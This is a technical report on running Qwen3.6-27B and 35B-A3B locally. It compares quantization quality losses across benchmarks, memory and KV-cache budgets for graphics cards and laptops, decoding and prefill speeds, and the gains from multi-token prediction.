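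The clearest evidence in Qwen3.6 that divergence can miss a loss in quality comes from Li and colleagues at MIT and Nvidia, who had an AI agent search for better ways to quantize the 35B-A3B. Changing the calibration data lowered one 4-bit candidate's divergence by 30%. But when it wrote complete answers to hard problems, 12 of 191 ran into the length limit, compared with 3 for the original model. Most of these were coding answers that kept repeating the same debugging steps. The problem did not show up in the divergence test because the test measures each position on text that the original model wrote, so the quantized model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

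Most changed tokens are harmless, though. Local users normally let the software pick tokens partly at random, and Migdał calculated that two such picks from the 16-bit model's own probabilities agree only 48.5% of the time. Randomness therefore changes far more tokens than quantization does. But random picks still follow the 16-bit model's probabilities, while a large quantization error can make a token likely when the 16-bit model gave it almost no probability.

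An agent can also notice a mistake and correct it, so its final score can hide extra errors. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, including both Qwen3.6 models and two of Google's Gemma 4 models. It used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which a model has to call the right tools over many turns. In telecom tasks, 4-bit weights raised the share of Gemma-4-31B's calls that went to tools not on its list from 19.5% to 38.3%, but its final score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model recovered about as often at either precision. When the scores were recalculated with only two failures allowed, the gap between the two precisions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7.

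Jang and colleagues also checked whether quantization did more damage later in a conversation, and found that it did not. The 4-bit model made between 1.3 and 2 times as many of these errors as the 16-bit model at every stage, and its error rate even fell in the longest contexts. A long session still gives an agent more chances to go wrong.

The researchers think rounding changes the model's choice mostly where two tokens were almost equally likely, so it makes existing mistakes more frequent and creates few new ones. That fits their data, in which only 3 of 1,646 bad calls named a tool that the 16-bit model had never wrongly used. The rare divergences above 2 in Unsloth's table are too large to come from such near-ties, and the researchers had no token probabilities to check for them.

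The DeltaNet layers carry a state from token to token, so errors could build up in it. *STEPQuant* (2026), a paper on storing that state with fewer bits, tested Qwen3.8-27B by adding a single error and reports that its effect averaged less than 5% of its initial size between 129 and 1,024 tokens later. This shows that old errors fade, but rounded weights add a new error at every token, and the test doesn't show that the total stays small.

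### Tests of quantized Qwen3.6 on tasks

Migdał concludes that at 4 bits and above, the 27B's quality is "basically the same" as the original's, and many local users agree. The table compares 16-bit and 4-bit scores for both Qwen3.6 models, in percent. AWQ and ParoQuant are 4-bit methods that use calibration text.

| Test | Who ran it | Model and format | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, telecom | Jang and colleagues | 27B, AWQ | 96.3 | 96.9 |
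| τ²-bench, retail | Jang and colleagues | 27B, AWQ | 53.3 | 54.2 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Jang and colleagues | 35B-A3B, AWQ | 98.2 | 96.3 |
| τ²-bench, retail | Jang and colleagues | 35B-A3B, AWQ | 59.9 | 60.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, coding problems | Li and colleagues | 35B-A3B, ParoQuant | 81.6 | 79.2 |
| Average of maths, science, coding and instruction-following | Li and colleagues | 35B-A3B, ParoQuant | 79.8 | 77.7 |
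| GPQA, science questions | Unsloth | 27B, NVFP4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| AIME 2025, maths problems | Unsloth | 27B, NVFP4 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| GPQA, science questions | Unsloth | 35B-A3B, NVFP4 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025, maths problems | Unsloth | 35B-A3B, NVFP4 | 92.5 | 92.3 |

The tool-calling results are encouraging. Each score covers 456 conversations, and none of the changes is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The Qwen3.6 models also didn't have Gemma's hidden problem. In telecom tasks, the 27B called tools outside its list in 0.38% of calls at 16 bits and 0.47% at 4 bits. However, the test can't rule out a loss of a few points, and the tasks were in customer service, so the results may not apply to programming.

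Li and colleagues found the largest average loss, 2.1 points with the best public 4-bit method. Their test is better suited to finding small differences in long reasoning because they allowed answers of up to 81,920 tokens and sampled each problem several times. Their own method reduced the loss to 0.8 points, so they had an interest in showing that existing methods leave room for improvement. Still, a drop of about two points is plausible, and it would be hard to notice in everyday use.

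In Unsloth's comparison, NVFP4 quantization raises some scores slightly and lowers others slightly, but no coding tests are included. Unsloth's model card, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-NVFP4*, also lists coding-agent scores, such as 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Those are Alibaba's scores for the 16-bit original, not the compressed file.

None of these researchers tested Q4_K_M, the file many people download, perhaps partly because GGUF files are awkward to evaluate. *GSQ* (2026), a paper on another quantization method, reports that the prompt formatting often failed and that more demanding tests were not feasible.

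Migdał did test GGUF versions of the 27B, spending $1,430 on rented GPUs. In blind comparisons of pairs of drawings made by the different versions, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash could not reliably distinguish between the 4-bit to 16-bit versions. On 120 AIME maths problems, every version with at least 4 bits scored close to the original's 70.8%. His results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, were inconclusive because it has only 89 tasks and the model often ran out of time, writing 10,000 to 30,000 tokens of reasoning before each action.

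The clearest result for an agent using Q4_K_M comes from the next dense model, Qwen3.8-27B. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał (2026) repeated Terminal-Bench with a three-hour limit, and the 17GB Q4_K_M version matched the 16-bit model. A 2-bit version scored noticeably lower and generated about a quarter more tokens on the tasks it solved. The files were Unsloth's, but Migdał tested them independently. The result probably also applies to Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size, but neither Migdał nor the other testers have confirmed this.

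Results from older coding models are a reason for some caution. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on competition problems, with a tool for running code. It found no significant loss at 4 bits, but the models sometimes worked differently. Before quantization, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 17 problems without running any code. With AWQ, it solved none that way, but made up for this by solving more after testing its code. All four models solved fewer than 15% of the problems, so the study could easily have missed a real loss.

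The loss from 4-bit quantization is also more noticeable in small models. In *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), NVFP4 cut the AIME 2025 score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 79.6% to 62.9%. Its LiveCodeBench score fell from 62.2% to 55.4%, with almost all of the loss on medium and hard problems. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a loss of only 1.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model, which is much closer in size to the Qwen3.6 models.

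Below 4 bits, the quantization method strongly affects quality. Li and colleagues tested two 3-bit versions of the 35B-A3B. The AWQ version averaged 35.8, while the GSQ version averaged 75.9, only 3.9 points below the original. Scores also varied widely among ordinary GGUF files in Migdał's maths test of the 27B, where Q3_K_M scored 73.3% and the slightly smaller Q3_K_S scored 54.2%. His smallest 2-bit file lost about 19 of 20 drawing comparisons against an average version. *Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2-bit and 3-bit models often use up their token limit on long problems before they finish reasoning.

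## How much memory is needed, and where the 22GB figure comes from

The claim that Qwen3.6 runs in 22GB of memory comes from Unsloth. It applies to the 35B-A3B at about 4 bits per weight, and it counts main memory and VRAM together. The estimate is sound for short conversations, but a coding agent needs more because the KV cache grows with every token the agent reads or writes.

### Unsloth's figures

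In April 2026, Unsloth wrote in its guide that the 35B-A3B could run on a Mac with 22GB of memory, although Apple doesn't sell a Mac with exactly that amount. After Alibaba released the second model, Unsloth updated the guide to give 18GB for the 27B and 22GB for the 35B-A3B. The guide's table has slightly different numbers, in GB:

| Model | 3-bit | 4-bit | 6-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
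| 27B | 15 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 55 |
| 35B-A3B | 17 | 23 | 30 | 38 | 70 |

Unsloth defines these as total memory, meaning main memory plus VRAM, or unified memory on a Mac. It doesn't explain why its text lists 22GB for the 35B-A3B while its table lists 23GB. The lower number is probably the size of the download, since InsiderLLM lists Unsloth's 4-bit file, UD-Q4_K_M, at 22.13GB. The table's figures are only 0.4 to 1.5GB larger than the files with matching labels. LM Studio, a program for running models at home, leaves even less room, with a 17GB minimum for the 27B, whose Q4_K_M file alone takes 16.8GB.

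The 35B-A3B can run on a computer with less than 22GB of VRAM. Bartlett (2026), in *GTX 1650 vs RTX 3060 on a 35B MoE*, ran it on an old graphics card with 4GB of VRAM, in a computer with 32GB of main memory, keeping the experts of 38 of the 40 layers in main memory. Keeping part of the model in main memory works less well for the dense 27B.

### Two kinds of gigabyte

Download pages list file sizes in gigabytes (GB) of a billion bytes each. Memory chips come in binary gigabytes, or gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger. A "24GB" graphics card holds 24GiB, or 25.8GB, and the 22.13GB file takes up 20.6GiB of it.

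Mixing the two units can understate the available memory by more than 2GB. *Running Qwen 35B MoE at 450k Context on a Single 32GB GPU* subtracts 28.5GB of weights and 0.8GB of overhead from 32GB, which leaves 2.7GB for context. But the card's reported memory is 32,607MiB, or 34.2GB. If the file size is in decimal gigabytes, as download sizes usually are, about 4.9GB is left.

InsiderLLM ran the 35B-A3B entirely on a 24GB RTX 3090, and with up to 8,192 tokens of context the model used at most 21.2GiB of VRAM. That is 22.8GB, very close to the 23GB in Unsloth's table.

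### The memory budget

The total has up to five parts:

memory = weights + KV cache + fixed state + working buffers + vision file

As an example, the estimate below is for Willison's drawing test, which used the Q4_K_M file of the 27B with a window of 65,536 tokens and without the vision file. It assumes that the software stores the cache in 16 bits per number and the DeltaNet state in 32.

| Part | Memory |
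|---|---|
| Weights | 15.7GiB |
| KV cache | 4.0GiB |
| Fixed state of the DeltaNet layers | 0.1GiB |
| Working buffers | 0.5 to 1GiB |
| Vision file | not loaded |
| Total | about 20.5GiB |

llama.cpp reserves the cache for the whole window when it starts. A short prompt therefore takes as much memory as a long one, and the owner can only free some by restarting with a smaller window.

The fixed state takes only about 150MB in the 27B and about 63MB in the 35B-A3B. The 27B has 48 DeltaNet layers with 48 states each, and each state is a 128 × 128 matrix, for a total of 37.7 million numbers.

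Working buffers hold intermediate results while the model runs, and their size depends on the software and its settings. If too little memory is left for them, a model that loads successfully may still fail in the middle of a session. In *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti*, the model loaded on a 16GB card with a window of 450,000 tokens and 414MB free, then ran out of memory on a long prompt. With a window of 400,000 tokens and 674MB free, it handled a prompt of about 108,000 tokens.

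The vision file is needed only for images and video. In 16 bits, the vision and multi-token prediction parts of the 27B together take about 1.8GB, so leaving out vision saves roughly 1GB. The instructions reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF* recommend a text-only mode in vLLM, a program for serving models, to make more room for the cache. Multi-token prediction uses about 1GB more memory, according to Unsloth. 1GB holds about 15,000 tokens of context for the 27B and about 49,000 for the 35B-A3B.

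### How fast the KV cache grows

Only the attention layers add to the cache, so its size per token is:

bytes per token = 2 × attention layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value. KV heads are the sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. At 16 bits, each number takes two bytes.

- The 27B needs 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token, or 64KiB. The full window of 262,144 tokens takes 16GiB.
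- The 35B-A3B needs 2 × 10 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 20,480 bytes per token, or 20KiB. The full window takes 5GiB.

llama.cpp logs that users have posted match this exactly. One shows 3,072MiB for the 27B with 49,152 tokens, and another 5,120MiB for the 35B-A3B with 262,144 tokens. *Qwen3.6-27B KV Cache Quantization in vLLM* (Marie, 2026) also gives 17.2GB (16GiB) for the 27B's full window.

Both caches are small for models of this size. In *The KV-Cache of Small MoEs*, Marie (2026) calculated 98,304 bytes per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier mixture of experts with attention in all 48 layers. Its cache would take 24GiB at 262,144 tokens, nearly five times as much as the 35B-A3B's. Qwen's design is not the most economical available, though. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano needs only 6,144 bytes per token.

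The 35B-A3B has a larger file than the 27B, but its cache grows more slowly, so the better choice for a given amount of memory depends on the context length. The next table shows the combined size of the weights in a typical 4-bit file and the 16-bit cache, excluding buffers.

| Context in tokens | 27B, Q4_K_M | 35B-A3B, UD-Q4_K_M |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 16.2GiB | 20.8GiB |
| 65,536 | 19.7GiB | 21.9GiB |
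| 128,000 | 23.5GiB | 23.1GiB |
| 262,144 | 31.7GiB | 25.6GiB |

With a context of about 118,000 tokens, both models need just under 23GiB of memory, which is nearly all that a 24GB card has available after leaving room for buffers. That context length is close to the 128,000 tokens Qwen recommends as a minimum. Alibaba used even larger windows for its own coding tests (200,000 tokens for SWE-bench and 256,000 for Terminal-Bench), so users with a 32,000-token window shouldn't expect the same results on long tasks.

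All of these figures are for one conversation at a time. Some harnesses run several agents in parallel, and each needs its own share of the cache. Marie gives the example of a 96GB device running the 27B without quantization. The weights take about 54GB and one full window takes 17.2GB, which leaves 24.8GB, enough for a second agent with a full window but not a third. On a 24GB card, two agents would have to split a window that is already tight for one.

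### Storing the cache in fewer bits

The cache can also be quantized. llama.cpp's 8-bit format, q8_0, stores numbers in blocks of 32 that share a 16-bit scale, so each number takes 8.5 bits. A cache for the full window then takes 8.5GiB for the 27B and 2.7GiB for the 35B-A3B. One user measured 8.7GB for the 27B, close to the calculated size. The 4-bit format, q4_0, reduces the two caches to 4.5GiB and 1.4GiB.

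Going from 16 to 8 bits is much more useful for the 27B. It frees 7.5GiB at full context length, enough to move from a 4-bit file to a 6-bit one. The 35B-A3B saves only 2.3GiB.

Rounding a key can change how well it matches a later query, so the model may attend to the wrong earlier token. This could matter more for coding agents, which need exact names from much earlier in a session, than for chat.

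Marie compared three 4-bit cache formats on the 27B in vLLM and found almost no loss in accuracy. That is encouraging, but most home users run llama.cpp, which uses different formats. *Running Qwen 35B MoE at 450k Context on a Single 32GB GPU* reports a small but measurable rise in perplexity with a 3-bit cache. Some users are more cautious, including one who trusts 8-bit caches only up to about 80,000 tokens. An 8-bit cache seems a reasonable default for an agent that would otherwise run short of context. It makes sense to test a 4-bit cache on long sessions from one's own work before relying on it.

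Some formats are also much slower than others, even at similar sizes. In *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti*, prompt processing for 7,500 tokens ran at 113 tokens per second with 5-bit keys and 4-bit values, compared with 1,585 for the plain 4-bit cache. llama.cpp probably had no efficient code for the mixed format and fell back on something slower. A 3-bit format called TurboQuant saved another 700MB, but after 108,000 tokens, generation ran at only 21 tokens per second, compared with 46 for the 4-bit cache. Marie also warns that a quantized cache can interfere with speculative decoding, which includes multi-token prediction.

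If a model produces gibberish, Unsloth suggests storing the cache as bf16, which covers a wider range of values than llama.cpp's default format. Both formats use 16 bits per value, so switching from the default takes no extra memory, but switching from an 8-bit cache nearly doubles the cache's size.

### What fits on a graphics card

The table gives estimates of how many tokens of context fit alongside some of Unsloth's files when everything is on the card. The estimates allow 1.25GiB for buffers, the fixed state and the small part of the memory that the card doesn't make available. "Full" means 262,144 tokens.

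| Card | Model and file | File size | Context, 16-bit cache | Context, 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16GB | 27B, Q3_K_M | 13.6GB | 34,000 | 65,000 |
| 16GB | 35B-A3B, UD-IQ3_XXS | 13.2GB | 128,000 | 241,000 |
| 24GB | 27B, Q4_K_M | 16.8GB | 116,000 | 219,000 |
| 24GB | 27B, Q5_K_M | 19.5GB | 75,000 | 141,000 |
| 24GB | 35B-A3B, UD-IQ4_XS | 17.7GB | full | full |
| 24GB | 35B-A3B, UD-Q4_K_M | 22.1GB | 112,000 | 211,000 |
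| 32GB | 27B, Q6_K | 22.5GB | 160,000 | full |
| 32GB | 27B, Q8_0 | 28.6GB | 67,000 | 127,000 |
| 32GB | 35B-A3B, UD-Q5_K_M | 26.5GB | full | full |
| 32GB | 35B-A3B, UD-Q6_K | 29.3GB | 181,000 | full |

On a 16GB card, both models fit only at around 3 bits, where quality depends heavily on the quantization method. The 35B-A3B is the more practical choice, because the 27B at that size has room for about a quarter of the context that Qwen advises. In *Qwen 3.6 35B on RTX 5060 Ti*, a 3-bit version of the 35B-A3B ran with the full context window and a 4-bit cache, leaving 756MB of the card's 16GB free. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the same card had room for only 163,000 tokens. That run also used a 4-bit cache, so the improvement came from a slightly smaller file and a newer version of llama.cpp that allocates memory more efficiently.

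Either model fits in 24GB at 4 bits, and tests have found little loss of quality at that level. With a 16-bit cache, both of the common 4-bit files fall just short of Qwen's advised minimum, but both meet it with an 8-bit cache. Someone who would rather not quantize the cache can use the smaller UD-IQ4_XS file of the 35B-A3B instead.

A 32GB card is most useful for the 27B, which can run at 6 bits with a long context. The 8-bit file also fits, but it halves the available context, and the gain in quality is probably too small to justify that.

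These numbers are roughly upper limits. One RTX 5090 owner reported fitting only about 48,000 tokens alongside a 5-bit version of the 27B, although the same arithmetic gives about 200,000. The owner didn't explain the difference, but a loaded vision file, a desktop with several screens and larger buffers can all use memory that is assumed to be free in the table.

### What fits on a laptop

On a laptop with unified memory, the model shares memory with the operating system and every other program. By default, macOS lets the graphics hardware use about two-thirds of the memory on a 32GB machine and about three-quarters on a 64GB one, which leaves 11GiB and 16GiB for everything else. An owner can raise the limit with a system command, but keeping roughly the default share free is sensible because a developer's laptop usually has a browser and an editor open, and a coding agent also starts compilers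 and test programs.

| Laptop | Model and file | Context, 16-bit cache | Context, 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32GB | 27B, Q4_K_M | 72,000 | 136,000 |
| 32GB | 35B-A3B, UD-IQ4_XS | 187,000 | full |
| 64GB | 27B, Q8_0 | full | full |
| 64GB | 35B-A3B, Q8_0 | full | full |

On a 32GB Mac, the 22.1GB file behind Unsloth's figure takes up 20.6GiB of the 21.3GiB available to the GPU by default, which leaves too little for buffers and a useful context. Unsloth also says its 4-bit files work well on a 24GB Mac. This is optimistic for the 35B-A3B, because the file would leave only 3.4GiB for the cache, macOS and everything else. Unsloth mentions that llama.cpp can read the missing parts from the drive when memory runs out, but this slows it down.

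The 27B is easier to fit. The owner of a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32GB reported that the Q4_K_M version used 15.9GB. That is barely more than the weights alone, which suggests a short context. A 64GB laptop avoids most of these compromises because it has room for either model at 8 bits with the full context window in a 16-bit cache.

### When the name leaves out part of the model

Memory needs are harder to estimate from the name of Qwen4-35B-A3B, the December successor, because the 35B figure leaves out a lookup table that adds 11.5GB. With the table, the UD-Q4_K_M download is 35.2GB, compared with 22.1GB for the same label in Qwen3.6. Choosing a smaller version doesn't shrink the table, because Unsloth ships the same table file with every version.

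The larger download doesn't require a larger graphics card, because the table can stay in main memory. InsiderLLM ran it this way on a computer with a 24GB RTX 3090, and the rest of the model used 22.3GiB of VRAM with up to 8,192 tokens of context. It also fit with 32,768 tokens. A Mac has no separate main memory, so the table takes up another 11.5GB unless the software reads it from the drive.

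## What determines the speed

A local model reads a prompt much faster than it writes an answer. It reads the prompt in a phase called prefill, processing hundreds of tokens together, then writes the answer one token at a time in a phase called decoding. On an RTX 3090, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reads more than 3,000 tokens per second but writes about 140. The chip's calculation speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, limits decoding.

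### Decoding and memory bandwidth

For each new token, the chip has to read every active weight from memory, and it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. Graphics hardware calculates much faster than it can fetch numbers, so it spends most of this time waiting for data. It can't normally work on several tokens at once, because each token depends on the one before. This sets a ceiling:

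tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Generating each token with the dense 27B requires reading nearly the whole model file. Willison generated 25.57 tokens per second with a 16.8GB file, so the laptop must have read about 25.57 × 16.8 = 430GB per second. The chip also reads the KV cache and the DeltaNet state but skips most of the embedding table, and these corrections nearly cancel out.

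Willison calls the laptop "my 128GB M5 MacBook Pro" in one post and an M5 Max in a post tagged “mlx”. Only an M5 Max could have read 430GB per second. Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications* lists a bandwidth of 153GB/s for the base chip, 307GB/s for the M5 Pro, and 460GB/s or 614GB/s for the M5 Max with 32 or 40 graphics cores, respectively. The 128GB of memory also fits an M5 Max, because the M5 Pro supports at most 64GB, according to HotHardware's *Apple Unveils MacBook Pro With M5 Pro And M5 Max*.

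Willison's laptop probably has the 40-core M5 Max. In *Qwen3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development* (2026), Migdał reports 18 tokens per second from an 8-bit version of the 27B on another 128GB M5 Max. Reading that file of about 28.6GB once per token takes roughly 515GB per second, more than the 32-core chip can deliver. If Willison's laptop has the same chip as Migdał's, its ceiling was 36.5 tokens per second, and it reached 70% of that.

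Other machines follow the same pattern. Sleeping Robots' *BeeLlama.cpp DFlash on Strix Halo* lists 6.46 tokens per second for a 33GB file on Strix Halo, an AMD chip with up to 128GB of unified memory. At that speed the chip reads 213GB/s, or 83% of its theoretical 256GB/s. An RTX 3090 has 936GB/s of bandwidth, according to Ollman's *From 25 to 283 tok/s*. In a test on techfordev, the card ran the 4-bit Qwen3.5-27B, which has the same architecture as Qwen3.6-27B, at 37.78 tokens per second, about 68% of the ceiling set by its bandwidth. The RTX 5090 has 1.8TB/s, and Hessling's *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis* reports an average of 52.1 tokens per second on one with a 5-bit file, nearly 60% of its ceiling.

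The formula can also help check reported speeds. A Hacker News user reported 20 to 25 tokens per second from an 8-bit Qwen3.5-27B on Strix Halo. Ordinary decoding at that speed would need at least 570GB per second of memory bandwidth, more than twice what the chip has. The user may have turned on speculative decoding, which produces several tokens per pass, or quoted the wrong number.

Speed matters more for these models than for ones that answer directly, because they write long reasoning before answering. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B used 1,950 to 3,340 tokens for answers of roughly 200 to 500 words. Generating those tokens at the speed of Willison's laptop would take about 75 to 130 seconds.

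Decoding also slows down as the context grows, because the chip reads the KV cache for every token it generates. With 131,072 tokens in a 16-bit cache, the 27B reads an extra 8.6GB per generated token, about half the size of its 4-bit weights. The 35B-A3B reads an extra 2.7GB, more than the size of its active weights.

### Why the mixture of experts isn't nine times as fast

The 35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, uses about 2.9 billion weights per token, while the dense 27B uses 25.6 billion. Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_M file of the 35B-A3B averages 5.1 bits per weight, so the GPU reads about 1.9GB per token, and an RTX 3090 could in theory produce about 500 tokens per second. InsiderLLM measured 173 on that card, and *Benchmarking Qwen 3.6 35B MoE (3B active) on an RTX 3090* (Thomas, 2026) measured 140. The 35B-A3B is about four times as fast as the 27B on the RTX 3090. On Migdał's laptop, with both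 models at 8 bits, it was five times as fast, at 93 tokens per second compared with 18.

At 173 tokens per second, each token takes 5.8 milliseconds, but reading 1.9GB takes only about 2 milliseconds. Much of the rest is probably overhead. In each of the 40 layers, the chip runs a token mixer, a router and nine small experts, and these jobs are too small to keep all of its memory channels busy. The 1.9GB figure is also probably too low, since Unsloth stores the mixers, which every token uses, at higher precision than the experts.

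Software matters more when overhead takes up so much of the time. Thomas got 122 tokens per second with a version of llama.cpp built on Vulkan, a graphics standard that works on many brands of card. Switching to a version built on Nvidia's CUDA raised this to 140. In *Tested every llama.cpp speculative-decode mode on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B + RTX 3090*, thc1006 (2026) got 136 with llama.cpp and 107 with Ollama, a program that simplifies running local models.

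Newer models aren't always faster, even at the same size. On a Mac Studio desktop, TerminalBytes measured 28.6 tokens per second for Qwen3.6-27B and 14.0 for Qwen3.8-27B, although both files are 17GB. TerminalBytes blames software that hasn't caught up with a new architecture. That may not fully explain the gap, because files for both models carry the same architecture label. The newer model used fewer tokens per answer, though, so the total times were close, at 67 seconds for one Qwen3.8 answer and 72 for Qwen3.6.

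### Prefill and long files

All the tokens of a prompt are available from the start, so the software can process them in batches (of 512 in Thomas's logs). The chip reads a weight once and uses it for many tokens, so calculation becomes the bottleneck.

In Thomas's test, the card processed 3,360 tokens per second, so a batch of 512 tokens took about 152 milliseconds. A batch that size uses almost every expert, so the card has to read nearly the whole 20.9GB file, but this takes only about 22 milliseconds, or about a seventh of the total time.

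For agents, prefill can take longer than decoding. Suppose an agent reads 20,000 tokens of source code and writes a 500-token edit. One Hacker News user measured 250 tokens per second for prefill and 12.4 for decoding with the 27B on Strix Halo. At those speeds, reading the code takes 80 seconds and writing the edit takes 40. With the 35B-A3B on Thomas's RTX 3090, reading takes about 6 seconds and writing about 4.

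Prefill also slows down on long prompts because the attention layers have to compare each token with more earlier tokens. When Hardware Corner tested the Qwen3.5 version of the 35B model on an RTX 5090, prefill took 0.6 seconds for a 4,000-token prompt, 40 seconds for a 131,000-token prompt, and 131 seconds for a full context window.

An agent doesn't have to wait this long at every step if the software keeps the previous step's KV cache and processes only the new tokens. A Mac owner on Hacker News says that oMLX, a program that also saves these caches to the drive, makes prefill "effectively instantaneous". That can only be true of text the model has already processed, since a newly opened file still needs full processing. If a harness changes something near the start of the conversation, the software also has to reprocess everything after the change.

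Apple's recent chips should help most with prefill. Apple (2026) added a Neural Accelerator, a unit for the calculations that AI models use, to each graphics core of the M5 Pro and M5 Max, and advertises over four times the peak AI computing power of the previous generation. Decoding can't speed up nearly as much because it depends on bandwidth. In SomeOddCodeGuy's *A New Toy*, an M5 Max laptop read a 4,654-token prompt in 3.2 seconds with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then took 7.1 seconds to write 483 tokens.

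### Measured speeds

The first table lists tests with stated settings, most of which used a fixed set of prompts or several runs. Speeds are in tokens per second. None of the tests used speculative decoding, and all kept the whole model in the graphics card's memory or in unified memory. A dash means the tester gave no figure.

| Hardware | Model and file | Context | Prefill | Decoding | Tester |
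|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | Qwen3.5-27B, Q4_K_M | – | – | 38 | techfordev |
| RTX 3090 | 35B-A3B, UD-Q4_K_M | empty | 5,891 | 173 | InsiderLLM |
| RTX 3090 | 35B-A3B, UD-Q4_K_M | 8,192 | 5,192 | 167 | InsiderLLM |
| RTX 3090 | 35B-A3B, UD-IQ4_NL_XL | 2,457-token prompt | 3,360 | 140 | Thomas |
| RTX 5090 | 27B, UD-Q5_K_XL | 32,000-token window | – | 52 | Hessling |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4,000 | 6,605 | 165 | Hardware Corner |
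| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 131,000 | 3,242 | 118 | Hardware Corner |
| Strix Halo | 27B, UD-Q8_K_XL | short | – | 6.5 | Sleeping Robots |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 27B, Q8_0 | – | – | 18 | Migdał |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 35B-A3B, 8-bit | – | – | 93 | Migdał |

InsiderLLM's figures for the RTX 3090 are higher than Thomas's, but InsiderLLM used a different file and a llama.cpp build from several months later, and generated only 128 tokens per run, while Thomas allowed up to 6,144. Decoding can be slower still on real coding prompts. In *Qwen3.6 GGUF Smoke Tests* (2026), the 35B-A3B decoded at 89 tokens per second on an RTX 3090 Ti with ten prompts from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues.

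The second table lists reports from individual users, who often leave out settings that affect the result.

| Hardware | Model and file | Context | Prefill | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 27B, Q5_K_M | – | – | 35 |
| RTX 4090 | 35B-A3B, Q4_K_M | – | – | 120 |
| RTX 5090 | 27B, Q6_K | 123,000 | – | 50 |
| RTX 5090 | 35B-A3B, NVFP4 | 192,000-token window | – | 145 |
| Radeon R9700 | 27B dense models | – | – | about 20 |
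| Radeon R9700 | models with 3 to 4 billion active parameters | – | – | about 80 |
| Strix Halo | 27B | – | 250 | 12.4 |
| Strix Halo | 35B-A3B | about 130,000 | 214 | 34.5 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 27B, Q4_K_M | short | – | 25.6 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4,654-token prompt | 1,453 | 68 |
| MacBook Pro, M1 Max | 27B, Q4_K_M | short | – | 9 |

The RTX 3090 figure comes from *Qwen3.6:27b Local Evaluation*. The 27B figure for the RTX 5090 comes from a Hacker News user quoted by Migdał, and the NVFP4 figure for the same card comes from *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090* by Mosai-Sys. Willison and SomeOddCodeGuy reported the M5 Max results, and Hacker News users reported the figures for the R9700, Strix Halo and M1 Max.

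Chan's *Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B for Local AI in 2026* probably understates the RTX 4090's speed. It also lists 135.7 tokens per second for the older RTX 3090 with well-chosen settings, and the 4090 should be at least as fast.

### Multi-token prediction

Decoding leaves most of the chip's calculating power unused. Speculative decoding uses this spare power to check several guessed tokens in one pass. Both Qwen3.6 models come with an extra part for making the guesses, called multi-token prediction (MTP). With two drafts at a time, it works like this:

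1. The MTP part uses the main model's latest internal vector to guess the next token, then uses that guess to draft the one after it.
2. The main model processes both drafts in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt, which gives its own prediction at each position.
3. The software compares the drafts with these predictions from left to right and accepts them until one doesn't match.
4. It replaces the first wrong draft with the main model's own token and discards any drafts after it. If both drafts are right, the same pass also supplies a third token.

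The drafts don't change the model's output, apart from tiny rounding differences. When the software picks tokens partly at random, it checks the drafts in a way that keeps the main model's probabilities the same.

If each draft has a probability a of passing, provided that the ones before it passed, and the MTP part drafts k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is:

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

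With a = 0.8 and two drafts, a pass produces an average of (1 − 0.512) / 0.2 = 2.44 tokens. Four drafts raise this to 3.36, a gain of less than one token per pass. Unsloth found that the share of drafts accepted fell from 83% to 50% with four drafts, and it recommends starting with two. Part of that drop comes from how the share is counted, because all the drafts after a wrong one also count as rejected.

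The speed-up is smaller than the number of tokens per pass, because drafting and checking take time too. Each draft needs the extra MTP layer and the large output matrix. In the mixture-of-experts model, the tokens being checked also use different experts. If the router selected experts at random, three tokens would use about 23 different experts in each layer, instead of the 8 that one token uses. The table estimates the speed-up with two drafts, counting only the weights the chip has to read, in billions.

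| | 27B | 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass | 25.6 | 2.9 |
| Additional experts for three tokens | – | 1.9 |
| Making two drafts | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Total | 29.0 | 6.0 |
| Increase in weights read | 1.13 times | 2.07 times |
| Speed-up at 2.44 tokens per pass | 2.2 times | 1.2 times |

MTP speeds up dense models more than the mixture-of-experts 35B-A3B. Unsloth advertises a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times, but its detailed results show 1.4 to 2 times for dense models and only 1.15 to 1.25 times for the 35B-A3B. Migdał independently found a similar difference on the M5 Max, where MTP raised the 27B from 18 to 32 tokens per second (1.8 times) and the 35B-A3B from 93 to 105 (1.13 times).

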